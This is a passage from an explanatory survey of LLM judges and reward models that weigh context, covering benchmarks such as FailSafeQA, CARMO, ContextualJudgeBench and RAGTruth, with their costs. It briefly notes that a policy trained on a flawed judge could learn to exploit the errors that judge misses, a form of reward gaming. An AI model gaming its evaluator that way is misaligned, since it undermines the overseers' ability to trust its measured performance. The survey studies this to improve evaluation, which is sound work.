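Kamble, Russak and colleagues (2025) select the relevant passages in advance in *Expect the Unexpected*. Their benchmark, FailSafeQA, contains questions about company annual reports, each cut to at most 25,000 tokens. A language model extracts the passages that support each reference answer, and a filter removes questions whose passages don't support the answer adequately. The judge then receives the rating criteria, the reference answer, those passages and the response, but not the report. Kamble and colleagues argue that this makes judging easy enough for a model weaker than the ones it grades, because models tend to do worse on longer inputs.

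The citations support the reference answer, though, and not necessarily the response. If a response correctly mentions a risk described elsewhere in the report, the judge cannot confirm it. The method also requires a reference answer, so it suits benchmarks better than new conversations.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) instead gives the judge other models' responses to the same source, with annotations marking their errors. Across four datasets, balanced accuracy (the mean of a judge's accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful responses) averaged 83.3% with the annotated responses and 75.6% with an existing judging prompt. The examples probably help by showing which details in the source are easy to get wrong, but someone has to annotate several responses for every new source.

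### Criteria written for each request

A judge can also restate the relevant context as a criterion. In Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, a language model first writes a list of criteria for the request, then scores each response on them. The total is a weighted sum:

$$S(x, y) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \beta_j\, s_j(x, y)$$

where $s_j$ is the score on criterion $j$ and $\beta_j$ is its weight.

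For the noodle conversation, a good criterion would be "contains no peanuts". Stating it would probably help, since Pitis and colleagues' original reward model did better on RPR with stated criteria than with scenarios that only implied them. But a person or model must first work out the criterion. The examples in the CARMO paper, such as depth of explanation and logical flow, are much more general. A list of only such criteria could make matters worse, because the judge would then score by criteria that leave out the allergy.

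Gupta and colleagues tried having the model write the criteria and score the responses in one call, and in two separate calls. With separate calls, the model scores every response to a request against the same criteria, and it did better on almost every subset of RewardBench. The table compares CARMO with an ordinary judging prompt, using averages over the four RewardBench categories.

| Model | Ordinary, average | CARMO, average | Ordinary, Chat-Hard | CARMO, Chat-Hard |
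|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.7 | 92.2 | 80.4 | 82.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.6 | 90.3 | 65.6 | 85.7 |
| GPT-4 | 90.1 | 90.0 | 79.9 | 78.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86.1 | 87.8 | 67.7 | 69.2 |

The gains for GPT-4o and Llama are small, and GPT-4 doesn't improve. GPT-4o-mini's large gain comes almost entirely from Chat-Hard, where it scores higher than GPT-4o does with the same method, a surprising result that needs to be rerun. Llama scores 69.2% on Chat-Hard, below the 73.9% it got with the paper's baseline prompt.

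Gupta and colleagues also prove that a reward model using only relevant features predicts the true reward better than one that uses irrelevant features in place of some relevant ones. But the proof assumes that CARMO's criteria are all relevant, which would need testing. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria can change from run to run and that writing them uses many tokens.

### Reasoning before the verdict

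A judge that writes out its reasoning can select context without a separate step, for example by noting that the user is allergic to peanuts. But the note may not influence the verdict. LongRM's judges sometimes wrote explanations that contradicted their verdicts.

The evidence that reasoning improves the use of context is weak. In the LongReward comparison, GLM-4 wrote an analysis of the two responses before choosing but did no better than the reward model without the document. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) found signs that extra computation at scoring time can make judges worse at context-based evaluation. In Subramanian's tests, reasoning helped GPT-5.6 much less on long contexts than on short, difficult pairs.

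Researchers could test how a judge's reasoning affects its verdict by making the same edit in two places. They would first change "the user is allergic to peanuts" to "the user loves peanuts" in the judge's reasoning and let the judge continue to a verdict. They would then make the change in the conversation instead and let the judge reason from scratch.

| Verdict changes after editing the reasoning | Verdict changes after editing the conversation | Likely explanation |
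|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The judge uses the allergy through its written reasoning |
| No | Yes | The judge uses the allergy, but the written reasoning mostly describes it |
| Yes | No | The reasoning affects the verdict but doesn't follow the conversation |
| No | No | The judge decides without using the allergy |

### ContextualJudgeBench

Xu and colleagues built ContextualJudgeBench to test judges on responses that should rely on a supplied text. It has 2,000 pairs, covering question answering and summarisation. The judge should apply four criteria in order:

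1. If only one response refuses to answer, decide whether the text contains enough information to answer.
2. If both responses answer, choose the more faithful one.
3. If they are equally faithful, choose the more complete one.
4. If they are equally complete, choose the more concise one.

The order determines which response wins when separate scores conflict, such as when one response is more relevant but less faithful. It is also strict, so a response with one trivial unsupported remark should lose to a faithful response that omits half of the important content.

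The refusal pairs are especially useful because the right response depends on the text. A judge that always preferred an answer to a refusal would be right only when the text contained the answer. Some faithfulness pairs may be easier to guess. In the paper's example, about the 2015 NBA draft, the worse response makes a claim about the Lakers that the text doesn't support, but it also repeats a statement almost word for word, so a judge could reject it without checking the text.

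OpenAI's o1 did best of the 20 models, with a consistent accuracy of 55.3%. SFRJudge-70B, a model trained as a judge, got 51.4%. Consistent accuracy usually means that the judge sees each pair in both orders and must choose correctly both times, so random choices would score 25%. By that definition, o1's ordinary accuracy could be between 55.3% and 77.7%, depending on how often it was right in only one order. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), changing the order flipped a generative judge's choices on 21.9% of items, compared with 0.2% for a reward model that scored responses one at a time.

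*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) later tested 14 open models and several specialised reward models on part of the benchmark. Before further training, most did only slightly better than chance, which was 50% because each pair needed just one correct comparison. These results aren't comparable with o1's. They may also understate what the open models can do, because Franzone and colleagues scored each response by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, which favours short responses. At an average of −0.5 per token, a 100-token response scores −50 and a 120-token response −60. Most of the models did better on conciseness than on completeness or refusal, as expected from this bias.

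Training with DPO on other pairs from ContextualJudgeBench improved an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model, especially on refusals. Franzone and colleagues also built a legal benchmark in which each question appears with and without the passage that answers it. The right response changes from answering to refusing when the passage is missing, much like the reversals in RPR. Their best training mixture raised accuracy on this benchmark by 25.6 points. The test set has only 156 pairs, but a gain that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The mixture included legal pairs balanced for length, so some of the gain may come from removing a length bias.

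### Judges of faithfulness in 2026

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compares gpt-6-sol, a generative model, with five decision models as judges of 2,675 responses from RAGTruth, a dataset that marks claims the source contradicts or doesn't support. The table shows gpt-6-sol and the two best decision models, with costs calculated from the paper's totals.

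| Judge | Balanced accuracy (%) | Unfaithful responses missed (%) | Faithful responses flagged (%) | Cost per 1,000 responses | Time per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pplx | 82.7 | 31.5 | 3.2 | $0.03 | 0.34 s |
| jev | 82.5 | 20.6 | 14.4 | $0.08 | 0.28 s |
| gpt-6-sol | 82.7 | 5.9 | 28.8 | $4.10 | 2.00 s |

The three judges have almost the same balanced accuracy but make very different errors. If 10% of a policy's responses were unfaithful, about 73% of gpt-6-sol's flags would be false alarms, compared with 30% of pplx's. But pplx would miss nearly a third of the unfaithful responses, and a policy trained on its verdicts could learn to make the kinds of errors pplx misses.

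The other three decision models scored between 64.0% and 75.8%, so a low price doesn't guarantee a good judge. The open decision model in *CLM-as-a-Judge* got 58.1% on a hallucination test, the same score it would have got by always choosing the first option.

Liu and colleagues asked gpt-6-sol for a verdict without an explanation, so the comparison doesn't test written reasoning. Judging by the costs, the decision models' inputs averaged under 2,000 tokens. The results therefore show how well judges check a short source, but not whether they can find one relevant sentence in a long document.

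Changing the judge can also change whether one model looks more faithful than another. In a small pilot, *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) compared answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Llama model. With Haiku as the judge, the two models differed slightly. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same answers, it found many more unsupported claims from both models, and the difference disappeared.

High accuracy doesn't prove that a judge relies on the source, since unfaithful responses may differ from faithful ones in other ways. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) offers a more direct test. It pairs original source texts with altered ones that contain a contradiction at a known place, without telling the judge where it is. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) compared safety judges with and without information explaining the user's request. This information consistently helped on one dataset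 but had no significant effect on another, while irrelevant information made little difference to most judges.

### Cost compared with a single scoring pass

For a 64,000-token document and a response with ten statements, LongReward makes about 30 calls to the judge. Sixteen extract the information used to judge completeness, ten check the statements, and the other four split the response and rate the remaining qualities. The extraction calls depend only on the document and the question, so several responses can share them. Ten responses would then take about 156 calls instead of 300.

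A discriminative reward model needs one pass per response. Because of the causal mask, software can compute the states over the context once and reuse them for every response.

A model's price can matter more than the number of calls. At the prices Liu and colleagues list, gpt-6-sol would cost about 13 cents to read 64,000 tokens once, and writing 150 tokens in each of LongReward's 30 calls would add 4.5 cents. pplx would cost about 0.13 cents to read the same number of tokens, if its context window were long enough.

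A cascade can save money by using a second judge only when the first is uncertain. On RAGTruth, Liu and colleagues' best cascade started with pplx and passed its least confident verdicts to another decision model. It reached 84.6% balanced accuracy at a small fraction of gpt-6-sol's cost. They used the test data to choose what share of verdicts to pass on, but choosing it on separate data lowered accuracy by at most half a point.

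In the same way, developers could run LongReward's extraction step only when a judge that uses little compute gives a low-confidence score. But a judge that missed the allergy might rate the satay as better with high confidence, and the cascade would then skip the extraction step, which is the step most likely to find the allergy.
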